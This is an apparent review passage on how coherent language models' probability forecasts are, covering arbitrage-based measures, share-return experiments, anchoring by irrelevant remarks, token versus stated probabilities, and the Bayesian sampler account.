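Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, point out that many measures treat two very different mistakes as equal. The probabilities of an event and its complement should sum to 1. A model that gives 0.5 and 0.6 is off by 0.1, and so is a model that gives 0.89 and 0.01. Andrews and Sarkar's measure assigns both a profit of 0.05. But the second model gives the complement a probability of 1% when asked about it directly, while its answer about the event implies 11%. Paleka and colleagues use their own measure, which is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

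The better scale depends on what is at stake. For a loss of a given size, an error of 10 percentage points matters as much at 50% as at 5%. But people often ask about a 1% risk because the loss would be enormous, and then the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal.

Log-odds reflect such differences, but they become infinite at 0 and 1. Potash therefore treats any answer below 0.01 as 0.01 and any answer above 0.99 as 0.99. On this scale, Gemini and GLM are equally incoherent on average. With limits of 0.001 and 0.999, however, Gemini's mean gap rises from 0.26 to 0.37, while GLM's hardly changes. In percentage points, GLM has the larger mean gap, 4.9 against Gemini's 3.5.

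Extreme answers can also hide incoherence. A model that is always certain passes any check that multiplies probabilities, because 1 × 1 = 1. Matta and colleagues found this in an open model from the Qwen family. On two-step questions, its verbalized probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1 and missed the required product by only 0.06 on average. Its sampling-based confidence missed by 0.26, yet had a calibration error only a third as large. The verbalized probabilities failed a different check. They should add up to 1 across the rival answers to a question, but their total was off by about 5.

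Potash avoids such easy passes by using only items whose true answer and cases have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Answering 50% to everything

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question also passes some coherence checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that this forecaster satisfies the rule for complements, gives the same answer however a question is worded, and satisfies the rule about cases when there are only two.

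Such a model would therefore get a perfect coherence score from Potash on the textile plant, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Its inaccuracy would show only in the error against the truth.

A coherence test needs a varied set of related questions to detect a model that answers 0.50 to every question. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events would be enough, because they include four ranges of which exactly one must occur. A gambler could sell the model a ticket on each range at 0.50, collect 2, and pay out 1 on the range that occurred, for a guaranteed profit of 1, or 0.25 per ticket.

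### Refusing to commit

*Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) describes a similar way a model can look coherent. Mohammad and Hasan gave four small open models 204 logic problems and asked, in separate questions, whether a conclusion followed from the premises and whether its opposite did. They counted a model as contradicting itself when its two probabilities of "yes" added up to more than one.

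Qwen2.5-3B had by far the best score, with an average excess of 0.025. But its two probabilities added up to only 0.115 on average, and it committed to an answer on 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama-1.1B's probabilities, by contrast, added up to 1.7 on average, and it contradicted itself on every problem.

In logic problems, a total below one isn't always a mistake, because the premises may support neither the conclusion nor its opposite. In ordinary forecasts, the total should be one, since either it rains tomorrow or it doesn't. Andrews and Sarkar's measure counts totals below one as well as above, so it would detect this error.

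A model can also avoid commitment by refusing to answer. If a test drops refused questions, a model that refuses some may look more coherent than one that attempts them all. Andrews and Sarkar resend a question after a refusal.

### The choice of events

The arbitrage profit can only stay the same or rise as researchers add events, so we can't compare a profit of 0.002 on 14 events with one of 0.002 on 100. Researchers can rank models only if the models answer the same questions.

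The kinds of events a test includes matter at least as much as how many it includes. In Potash's study, each model's probabilities for the possible cases typically added up to within 0.02 of one, so a test that checked only whether they added up to one would have found almost nothing wrong with Haiku or Gemini.

The questions must also have the logical relation that the test assumes. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but warn that readers could still think some of them describe different events, in which case different answers would be reasonable. Real forecasting questions also come with fine print about dates and sources. Paleka and colleagues had a language model reject pairs in which the fine print of one question didn't exactly negate that of the other. This problem hardly arises with ranges of share returns, because the numbers determine how the ranges are related.

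Andrews adds that a test should give the model the same role throughout, such as a weather forecaster. A model told to answer once as an optimist and once as a pessimist may give conflicting probabilities because it is following instructions.

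## How coherent are forecasts when each question is asked on its own?

Andrews and Sarkar sent models 365,100 requests for probabilities, nearly all about a single event in a separate session. All 15 models they tested gave incoherent answers, but some models were about a hundred times more incoherent than others.

### Fourteen questions about one share

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and picked two shares at random for each, which gave them 100 stock-days (one share on one date). For each stock-day, the model was given the share's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and estimated the probabilities of the 14 events described in the previous section. We call the four ranges behind those events a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise.

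Most of the study uses GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that anyone can download. Andrews and Sarkar chose it partly because it had looked unusually coherent in their early tests. They asked it every question five times and separately calculated the arbitrage profit for each round.

The average profit was 0.0021 per unit staked (95% confidence interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). Since the profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of estimates, at least one of the 14 estimates would have to change by about 0.2 percentage points to make the set coherent on an average stock-day. For an event and its complement, the same level of incoherence would mean that the two probabilities add up to 100.4% instead of 100%.

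Some stock-days were worse, with a profit of at least 0.005 on 15 of them and at least 0.01 on six. But even an inconsistency of one percentage point rarely changes a decision. In the earlier insurance example, where the policy was worth buying above a probability of 0.20, it would matter only if the model's estimate was very close to 0.20.

### Fifteen models compared

Andrews and Sarkar then asked the same questions, once each, of 14 other models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 15 models form 105 pairs to compare.

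| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Pairs of models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit | 0.0021 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.1994 (Mistral Small 3.2) | 101 of 105 |
| Brier score | 0.1966 | 0.2157 | 32 of 105 |

A profit of 0.1994 is a serious failure because it means that, on an average stock-day, at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's estimates was off by about 20 percentage points or more. The probabilities of an event and its complement would have to add up to 140% or 60% to produce a profit that large.

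GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, ahead of much more capable ones released a year later, so coherence on this test didn't simply follow general ability. However, each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so some may have reasoned less than others before answering.

The Brier scores are close together because nobody can predict the next day's return well. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would still average about 0.20 on these 14 events. Squaring the errors also shrinks the differences between models. If every estimate were off from the true probability by 14 percentage points, the score would rise by only about 0.02, which is roughly the gap between the best and worst models in the table.

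The Brier score also reflects luck, because it depends on what the shares did on 100 particular days. The arbitrage profit doesn't use the actual returns, so it can distinguish between models that the Brier score can't, although the two measures rank the models in a similar order.

Several of the models were trained on text from after the end of 2025, which may have included some of the returns they were forecasting. This could have improved their Brier scores, but it can't explain their incoherence, because a model that had memorized the outcomes would have given coherent answers.

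### Questions that link two shares or two days

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two shares, A and B, side by side. They asked it the usual 14 questions about each share and 16 more about the two together, such as whether A would have a large fall and B a small rise. They still asked each question in a separate session.

Showing the model the returns for B was alone enough to make its estimates for A less coherent. Adding the 16 joint questions raised the profit by a further 0.0024 (95% confidence interval 0.0020 to 0.0030), more than the entire profit in the original experiment.

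Joint questions cause trouble because they add rules that the estimates have to satisfy. If A has a large fall, B must do one of four things, so the probability of a large fall in A must equal the sum of four joint probabilities. Suppose a model gives these answers:

| Event | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A has a large fall | 0.16 |
| A has a large fall and B has a large fall | 0.06 |
| A has a large fall and B has a small fall | 0.05 |
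| A has a large fall and B has a small rise | 0.04 |
| A has a large fall and B has a large rise | 0.03 |

None of these numbers looks odd by itself, but the last four add up to 0.18 instead of 0.16. A gambler can buy a fifth of a ticket on the first event, sell a fifth of a ticket on each of the others, and keep 0.02/5, or 0.004, whatever happens.

Questions linking several days also raised incoherence when Andrews and Sarkar asked about up to four days ahead, which took 248 events. They could only make fair comparisons between questions that covered the same number of days, because the prompt's introduction also affected the answers. GPT-OSS-120B's estimates for the next day were more coherent when it was told in the introduction to think about the next three days than when only two were mentioned.

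These results don't yet prove that the links are to blame. The arbitrage profit can never fall when researchers add questions, so the increase might come from the number of questions alone. To rule this out, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of the same size. Every set contained the four ranges for share A and four joint events. In a "linked" set, the joint events cover everything that can happen to B in one of A's ranges. In a "dispersed" set, they are spread over all of A's ranges:

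| Linked set | Dispersed set |
|---|---|
| A large fall, B large fall | A large fall, B large fall |
| A large fall, B small fall | A small fall, B small fall |
| A large fall, B small rise | A small rise, B small rise |
| A large fall, B large rise | A large rise, B large rise |

In the linked set, the four joint probabilities must add up exactly to the probability of a large fall in A. In the dispersed set, each joint probability only has to not exceed the probability of A's range, which is much easier to satisfy.

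The linked sets had a higher profit than the dispersed sets, by 0.00097 on average for two shares and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison for two days. The researchers used every version of the two-share sets, so each of the 16 joint events appeared equally often in linked and dispersed sets, and the two-share difference can't come from some events being harder to judge than others.

People can easily ask linked questions without noticing. A couple might ask how likely one partner is to lose their job, then how likely that partner is to lose it while the other keeps theirs, and later how likely both are to lose their jobs. The last two probabilities have to add up to the first.

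### Asking several questions at once

Putting all 14 questions about a share into one request nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The remaining incoherence was about what rounding to four decimal places would produce. The model can evidently follow the rules of probability when one request includes all the events, since it can estimate the probability of each of the four ranges and add them up.

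Asking questions in smaller groups reduced incoherence when a request paired an event with its complement, but increased it when the paired events had weaker logical connections.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a related effect in newer models. One item describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking and keeps a list of every bird he has seen. The models estimated how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck, and how likely he was to both drive one and belong to a birdwatching club. The second probability can't be higher than the first.

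Jhang subtracted the probability of driving a truck from that of the conjunction and compared the result when the models answered the questions separately and together. On average, the difference was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher with separate questions in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A higher average doesn't mean that the models broke the rule more often. With separate questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, still rated the conjunction as less likely on average than driving a truck, as it should, but by a smaller margin.

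Grouping related questions didn't make the estimates more coherent for Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Li and colleagues asked it ten related questions about each text, first separately and then in one request. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to one, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average in both cases. GPT-OSS-120B can reason about the whole list before it answers. Jev may estimate each probability separately even when the questions arrive together, but its design isn't public.

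### Repeated answers, instructions and news

Averaging several answers to each question made GPT-OSS-120B only a little more coherent, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five rounds.

When Andrews and Sarkar told the model how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range, its estimates became more coherent. But when they told it to count the returns itself, use the results as starting estimates and then apply its judgment, its estimates became much less coherent.

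A careful person could follow this procedure without contradiction, but a model that answers each question in a separate session has to count again every time and can make different mistakes. It can also adjust its starting estimates differently from one session to the next. Andrews and Sarkar didn't test either explanation, though a counting mistake would fit the example in the previous section, where the model may have miscounted by two days.

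Naming the company also increased incoherence somewhat, and adding a news headline about the company increased it a lot. A headline may well make a forecast more accurate, but the model has to adjust each probability by the right amount. If good news adds five percentage points to the chance that the share will rise, it must take five points from the chance that it won't. Nothing ensures that the two changes match when the model estimates each probability in a separate session.

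### Remarks that shouldn't matter

Users often mention things that have nothing to do with their question. Andrews and Sarkar tested seven such remarks by adding each one to all 14 questions. Six of them significantly increased incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70%. In the other four, the user said they were scared about the share, felt optimistic, had invested a tenth of their savings in the company, or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. They don't list the seventh, a remark about loving gambling, as having a significant effect.

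The gut feeling and the optimism had the largest effects, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence about tenfold. An optimistic user might conceivably know something about the share, but that would only justify different estimates, which should still be coherent.

A small pull towards 70% is enough for a tenfold increase. Suppose the model would otherwise give coherent estimates for the four ranges, and the remark moves each of them 5% of the way towards 0.70:

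| Range | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall | 0.16 | 0.187 |
| Small fall | 0.34 | 0.358 |
| Small rise | 0.34 | 0.358 |
| Large rise | 0.16 | 0.187 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.09 |

No estimate has changed by more than three percentage points, but a gambler can now sell a quarter of a ticket on each range and make a sure profit of 0.09/4, or about 0.022. That is ten times GPT-OSS-120B's average when the questions are asked without any remark. The increase comes from applying the same 70% to every question, even though the four ranges can't all be near 70% likely.

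Psychologists call this kind of pull anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models with little confidence in their answers are susceptible to it even when those answers are right. A model has little reason to be confident when it forecasts next-day returns.

Jhang measured anchoring by showing models a random number before they estimated a factual quantity. When the random number changed, estimates from Qwen3-8B, a small model, shifted by almost as much, while those from GPT-OSS-120B shifted by only about 4% as much. The questions didn't ask for probabilities, so this result may not apply to forecasts, but a 4% anchoring effect would be nearly enough to produce the numbers in the table.

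### Returns two to ten years ahead

A coherence test doesn't need outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to the distant future. They asked GPT-OSS-120B about a share's return on a single trading day 2, 5 or 10 years after the original date, assuming the company was still listed.

| Forecast for | Average arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| The next trading day | 0.0021 |
| A day 2 years later | 0.0080 |
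| A day 5 years later | 0.0070 |
| A day 10 years later | 0.0077 |

The model's forecasts were about three to four times as incoherent for these distant days as for the next day. Distance in time may not be the cause, because incoherence didn't grow between 2 and 10 years ahead, and the distant questions also came with longer, more complicated instructions.

### Do strong models pass simple checks?

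Older models often failed even the simplest checks. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) collected 517 uncertain claims, such as one about the average IQ of left-handed people, along with each claim's negation, a more specific version and a more general one. They tested six models on 400 of the claims and GPT-4o on only 100 to limit the cost.

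GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of pairs. For Llama 3, a small open model, this happened in 94% of pairs. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference on average.

GPT-4o also gave the more specific claim a lower probability than the original in only 66% of pairs. But Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% will often give two similar claims the same number, so some of these failures may come from rounding.

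GPT-5 did far better in the study by Imannezhad and colleagues that Li and colleagues cite. It repeated an experiment in which people estimated the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states in the 2020 election. For each of the 553 participants, GPT-5 answered as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state, and gave 78 probabilities.

| | GPT-5 | Human participants |
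|---|---|---|
| Average amount by which the two candidates' chances in a state missed a total of 1 | 0.00004 | 0.248 |
| Conjunctions judged more likely than one of their parts | 18.8% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 was almost perfect on complements, but it broke the conjunction rule in nearly a fifth of its judgments. It still did better than people, and information about the election result doesn't seem to explain why. When the researchers asked it about an imaginary 2028 election, it broke the rule even less often, in 12.9% of judgments.

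GPT-5's context included its last seven questions and answers, so its near-perfect complements don't show how coherent its estimates would be if users asked each question in a separate conversation. The six questions about single states came first, so when it estimated Trump's chance in Ohio, any earlier estimate for Biden in Ohio was still in its context. It made more mistakes on the conjunctions, perhaps partly because its estimates for single states could have dropped out of its context by then.

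Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, did ask about complements separately. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as one about someone taking an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and the probability of failure. These are some of the average totals, which should all be 100%:

| Model | Success plus failure |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | 116.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 110.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 106.3% |
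| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% |

GPT-5.4's totals missed 100% by an average of ten percentage points here, even though it is newer than the GPT-5 model that was almost perfect on the election questions. The typical miss on a single scenario may be larger, because totals above and below 100% partly cancel in these averages.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism. But the total doesn't show which estimate is too high, and a model that overestimated only the chance of failure would also have a total above 100%. The figures are therefore better evidence of incoherence than of optimism.

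The models made these errors only when they had to come up with a probability themselves. When a scenario stated the probability, for example by giving a 25% acceptance rate, they could repeat the number or subtract it from 100.

Success on one simple rule also doesn't guarantee success on others. Five of Cho and Koshiyama's models broke the rule for conjunctions in at most 10% of cases. But when the researchers gradually strengthened or weakened the evidence for an outcome, the same models moved a probability in the wrong direction in 27% to 47% of cases. Potash found that seven newer models almost always passed simple checks, but some failed his harder test.

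An error that looks small in a pair of Jev's probabilities can grow in a larger group. Li and colleagues asked Jev separately about three labels, exactly one of which applied to each text, so the three probabilities should have added up to 1. They added up to 1.14 on average. This error of 0.14 is more than twice the 0.064 for a statement and its negation. Jev tends to give each label slightly too much probability, and the sum over three labels includes that excess three times.

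### How far do the share results generalize?

Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that they tested only one subject, share returns, and tried their changes to the prompt on only one model. They haven't shown that the 15 models would rank in the same order if the questions came with a headline or a stray remark.

Both their study and Cho and Koshiyama's tested GPT-OSS-120B, so we can compare its coherence on everyday scenarios and share questions. On the everyday scenarios, its estimates for success and failure added up to 106.3% on average. A gambler betting against such a pair of estimates would make a sure profit of about 0.03 per unit staked, roughly 15 times the 0.0021 from the share questions.

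The share questions may be easier to answer coherently because the model has 60 past returns to count, so it can reach much the same numbers in every session. A question about whether a friend's business will survive comes with no such data. The 0.0021 therefore probably makes the model look more coherent than it would be on personal questions.

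## Is there a single belief behind the numbers a model gives?

In the insurance example, the model put the user's chance of losing their job at 0.30 and their chance of keeping it at 0.85. The model may have two conflicting beliefs. It may have one coherent belief, say 0.22 for losing the job and 0.78 for keeping it, and report it badly. Or it may have no settled view and produce a new number for each question.

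A "belief" here is a stable quantity that would explain a model's answers and choices, and it doesn't require a mind. Whether a model has such a belief matters in practice because a better question might recover one that was badly reported, but it can't help if none exists.

### One model, two sets of numbers

If a model has one belief, any two accurate ways of measuring it should agree. Li and colleagues compared the token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B with its verbalized probabilities on 160 items. In 100 of them, the model had to judge whether one sentence made another definitely true, definitely false or neither. The other 60 were passages from medical research that pointed to a yes, a no or no clear answer.

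Exactly one of three labels therefore applied to each item. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. Their tenth question was which of the three applied.

They put the same questions to Jev, a "typed-decision" model. The developer declares the type of answer each question needs. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, Jev can choose among options, score something against a rubric or estimate whether a statement is true. It writes no text, so no written answer can disagree with its probabilities.

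Because exactly one of the three labels applies, coherent probabilities must average 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for "the label is not X". The actual averages were:

| | "The label is X" | "The label is not X" | Sum | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.293 |
| Qwen, verbalized probabilities | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.122 |
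| Jev | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.064 |

The last column shows how far a typical pair's sum was from one. The average sum is closer to one because some pairs summed to more than one and others to less.

Qwen's token probabilities are too low on average, while its verbalized probabilities are too high. They can't both accurately reflect one belief, so at least one method distorts whatever the model's judgment is. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how they extract probabilities from the model rather than from its underlying judgment.

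A coherent belief could lie behind the token probabilities. For the label for "definitely true", Qwen gave an average probability of 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it did not. Suppose its underlying beliefs were 0.29 and 0.71, but a bias against answering "yes" divided the odds of "yes" by about 3.4 each time. That would produce 0.11 and 0.42.

However, a tilt of the right size can explain any two numbers, so the same tilt would also have to work for other labels. That looks unlikely, because the two probabilities should sum to one, and their sum was off by 0.48 on this label but by only about 0.1 on the label for "definitely false". The word "not" doesn't seem to be the problem either. When the researchers avoided it by asking whether one of the other two labels applied, Qwen's token probabilities averaged only 0.43, even further below the 0.67 that coherence requires.

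About 70% of Qwen's verbalized probabilities were either 0.05 or 0.95, so if the model makes finer distinctions, these numbers mostly don't reflect them.

Jev and Qwen largely agreed on which labels were likely, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between Jev's probabilities and Qwen's token probabilities. But they were incoherent on different items, and the correlation between the sizes of their misses was only 0.18. We would expect this if the two systems judged the texts similarly but each distorted its answers differently.

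Jev's incoherence isn't random noise, because its answers changed far too little when it was asked the same questions twice to explain a miss of 0.064. Some of the incoherence may come from sensitivity to wording. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event here, yet Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average. Li and colleagues didn't test several wordings of the same form, and they tested only one language model, with its reasoning switched off.

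### What is a token probability a probability of?

Token probabilities are probabilities of pieces of text, so they may not be more direct evidence of what a model believes than the numbers it writes, even though the model computes them first.

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, gave 12 openly available models unfinished stories about chance events. One story described the roll of a fair die and stopped just before the number. When asked directly, the models could give the correct probability of 1/6 for each face, but when they continued the story, they put far too much probability on a roll of 1.

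Mondal and colleagues call the continuation the model's "revealed belief" and treat the difference as a sign that the models handle uncertainty less well than their answers suggest. A less troubling explanation is that a model continuing a story predicts what a writer would put next, and writers may not mention all six faces equally often. In that case the model has separate beliefs about dice and stories that don't conflict, and someone who wants to know about the die should use the 1/6.

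This explanation works less well for exam questions, where both methods are supposed to measure confidence in an answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small models on hard questions with ten options, and the models got 16% to 29% of them right. Their stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities for the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

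The methods can also favour different answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that on exam questions in African languages, models chose the same option only 73% of the time when prompted for a verbalized confidence and when prompted for a token probability. If a model picks option B under one prompt and option C under the other, rescaling its confidence can't reconcile the two, and it may have no settled belief about the answer.

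Studies also disagree about which measure of a model's confidence is best. In African languages, the verbalized confidences were worse calibrated than the token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* cites one study in which verbalized confidence was better calibrated than a measure from repeated sampling, and another in which agreement among repeated answers did better than verbalized confidence. It adds that the ranking can change with how researchers compare the measures, even when the answers stay the same.

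### Confidence from repeated answers

Matta and colleagues compared verbalized confidence, token probabilities and agreement among sixteen answers, mostly in a Qwen model that reasons before it answers. Agreement ranked a right answer above a wrong one 82.5% of the time, compared with 60% for token probabilities and 56% for verbalized confidence. But measuring agreement also appeared to reveal serious incoherence.

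To answer a question about where the director of a certain film was born, a model has to work out who directed the film and then where that person was born. An easier version names the director and asks only for the birthplace. Matta and colleagues reason that anyone who can answer the full question can also answer the easier one, so a model should never be more confident on the full question. When confidence was measured by agreement, the model was more confident on the full question 31% of the time.

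Its verbalized probabilities broke this rule only about 5% of the time. Matta and colleagues attribute the low rate to the same extreme values that helped the probabilities pass the earlier multiplication check.

The 31% probably overstates the incoherence, though, because the easier question also gives the model new information. Imagine a model that is 90% sure Smith directed the film and certain that Smith was born in France. In fact the director was Jones, and the model thinks Jones is equally likely to have been born in France or Spain. Its probability that the director was born in France is

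0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

Once the question names Jones as the director, this probability drops to 0.5. The model is less confident on the easier question, but it is coherent, because it was wrong about the director and has updated on the correct name.

The test that multiplies the confidence in the two steps has the same problem. It counts only the route through the correct director, which gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for this model, so it would show an error of 0.90 where there is none. We don't know how many of the violations are of this kind, but models are often confidently wrong about obscure facts.

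Matta and colleagues acknowledge that even a real violation would have two possible explanations. The model's beliefs may be incoherent, or agreement among its answers may be a poor measure of them. They propose checking whether the measure stays the same when the question is reworded. If it does and the violations remain, the beliefs are incoherent. In their own data, rewording a question changed agreement by 0.163 on average, so by this standard incoherent beliefs alone can't explain the violations.

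### Are calibration and coherence independent?

Matta and colleagues also claim that changes which improve calibration leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, and take this as a sign that calibration and coherence are independent. Their experiments only partly support this claim. In one, they told a small Llama model to think step by step. In another, they compared a larger Llama model with a version further trained on human preferences.

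| | Calibration error | Error on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking step by step | 22% lower | 41% lower |
| Training on human preferences | 11% lower | 15% higher |

Step-by-step reasoning therefore reduced both errors, the coherence error more than the calibration error, but barely changed the model's sensitivity to rewording. The extra training did make calibration and coherence diverge, and after it the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With one pair of models for each comparison and 200 questions per task, the results show that calibration and coherence can change separately, but not that they are unrelated.

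There is also a logical reason to expect incoherence and miscalibration to occur together. The Qwen model's verbalized confidences in rival answers added up to about six. At most one of those answers can be right, so the confidences were too high by at least about five in total, which makes them miscalibrated as well as incoherent. Li and colleagues make the same point about Jev, which gave an average probability of 0.38 to statements of which exactly a third were true. Incoherence that is consistently in one direction shows up as miscalibration as long as researchers score all the related questions.

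### The Bayesian sampler

Psychologists have an account of human judgment in which a coherent belief produces incoherent answers. In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths proposed in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that it might also apply to language models.

In one study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models gave probabilities for 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about politics. For a pair such as "rainy" and "cold", they estimated the probability of each event and of combinations such as "rainy and cold", "rainy or cold" and "cold but not rainy". Their answers broke the rules of probability in the same pattern as people's do.

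The account, called the Bayesian sampler, explains this pattern in three steps:

1. The person has a coherent underlying probability for the event, θ, but can't read it off directly.
2. They bring to mind *N* examples, such as imagined December days, and count the number *x* in which the event happens.
3. Because a few examples could mislead them, they pull the result towards 0.5 and answer (*x* + β)/(*N* + 2β). The number β sets the strength of the pull.

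With *N* = 8 and β = 1, the answer is (*x* + 1)/10, as if the person had added one imaginary example where the event happens and one where it doesn't. Someone who imagines rain on all eight days answers 0.9 instead of 1. On average the answer is 0.8θ + 0.1, so the following coherent beliefs would produce these answers:

| | Underlying belief | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.30 | 0.34 |
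| Cold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rainy and cold | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Rainy but not cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Cold but not rainy | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rainy or cold | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The numbers still follow some rules of probability. The probabilities of "rainy" and "cold" should add up to the same total as those of "rainy and cold" and "rainy or cold", and both totals are 0.84. The probabilities of an event and its complement also add up to one on average, because the pull raises one by as much as it lowers the other.

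Other rules fail because the pull adds 0.1 to each answer and there are more answers on one side of the equation than on the other. "Rainy" and "cold but not rainy" should add up to "rainy or cold", but with two answers on one side and one on the other, their total is 0.76 instead of 0.66. With three answers on one side and one on the other, the error doubles. "Rainy but not cold", "cold but not rainy" and "rainy and cold" add up to 0.86, which is 0.20 too high. Both people and the 2024 models showed this pattern, with almost no error in the balanced rules and twice as much error when the imbalance was twice as large.

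The account also predicts how much answers vary when a question is repeated. The variance is *N*θ(1 − θ)/(*N* + 2β)², which is largest when θ is 0.5 and smallest near 0 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths also found this pattern. The larger models in each family were more coherent and varied less, as if they had drawn more samples.

A rival account is that people misread some of their examples. If they count one example in ten the wrong way round, the average answer is again 0.8θ + 0.1, so the averages in the table fit both accounts. Zhu and Griffiths admit that they can't decide between the two from their data. They prefer the sampler because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent to averaging over possible underlying probabilities. One of those assumptions is that the order of the data doesn't matter, which they acknowledge may not hold for individual tokens.

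If either account is right, there is a coherent belief behind the incoherent answers. But the pattern doesn't prove it, because a model that drew no examples would answer 0.5 to everything, and its errors would also grow with the imbalance.

### Does the sampler fit newer models?

Two of Jev's averages fit it surprisingly well. Moving the coherent averages of 1/3 and 2/3 a little more than a quarter of the way towards 0.5 gives 0.38 and 0.62, which are Jev's averages for "the label is X" and "the label is either Y or Z". Its average for "the label is not X" doesn't fit, since it stayed at 0.67.

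Jev's answers also vary too little to be based on a handful of examples. When a question was repeated, its answers differed by only 0.012 on average, and that consistency would require hundreds of examples or more. The account also doesn't fit Qwen's token probabilities in the same experiment. A pull towards 0.5 should make the probabilities of three rival labels add up to more than one, but Qwen's added up to 0.71.

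In the election study by Imannezhad and colleagues, GPT-5's answers for an event and its complement added up to almost exactly one. A sampler's pairs would add up to one only on average, and with eight examples per answer, individual pairs would often miss by 0.1 or more. GPT-5 usually had access to its earlier answers, which may explain some of the precision, but Imannezhad and colleagues also found that older psychological models without random noise fit its remaining errors better than newer models with noise. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five rounds to 95% of the questions about shares.

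In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 25 to 30 people on each of 210 uncertain inferences. The human answers were graded and varied, and none of eight reasoning models consistently reproduced that spread. This is weaker evidence against the sampler, because much of the human spread must come from differences between people rather than one person's changing answers.

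Current models therefore no longer seem to base their answers on a few random examples, although some may still pull their answers towards the middle.

### Do stated probabilities explain a model's choices?

Economists can't observe people's beliefs, so they often judge a stated probability by whether it predicts what the person does. Yamin and colleagues applied this idea to medical diagnosis. They described patients to a model and asked in one session how likely a condition was, and in a separate session whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning.

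The main test works even if we don't know how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of being ill, and 30 of them turn out to be ill. If the 0.30 reflects all the information the model has about who is ill, the model should diagnose roughly the same share of sick and healthy patients. If it diagnoses 12 of the 30 sick patients (40%) but only 7 of the 70 healthy ones (10%), its decisions must draw on information that the 0.30 leaves out.

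All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, so the stated probabilities can't be the exact beliefs behind the decisions. But many of the failures were small. Yamin and colleagues predicted each decision from the stated probability, then checked how much the prediction improved when they added the patient's true condition. For some combinations it didn't improve at all, and the largest improvement was 23%. Some of the improvement might come from details of the case that affect a decision for other reasons, but in 12 of the 16 combinations the true condition still improved the prediction after they had allowed for those details.

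A noisy report of a single belief would also fail this test. When the researchers repeated the same question, the stated probabilities typically varied by about 0.1. If a model's belief is 0.40 but it writes 0.30, a decision based on the 0.40 will look as though it used hidden information. The failures are therefore evidence against treating a stated number as the belief itself, but the model may still have a single belief that it reports imperfectly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) give some support to this reading in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* The probabilities they recovered from models' internal states during games were usually more accurate than the ones the models stated.

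Other results also suggest that the numbers carry some of the information behind the choices. A model that gives a disease a higher probability should be more likely to diagnose it. When choosing between diagnosing a condition and ruling it out, the models almost always followed this rule, except that Llama broke it in half of the comparisons for diabetes. The models broke the rule more often when one option was to defer.

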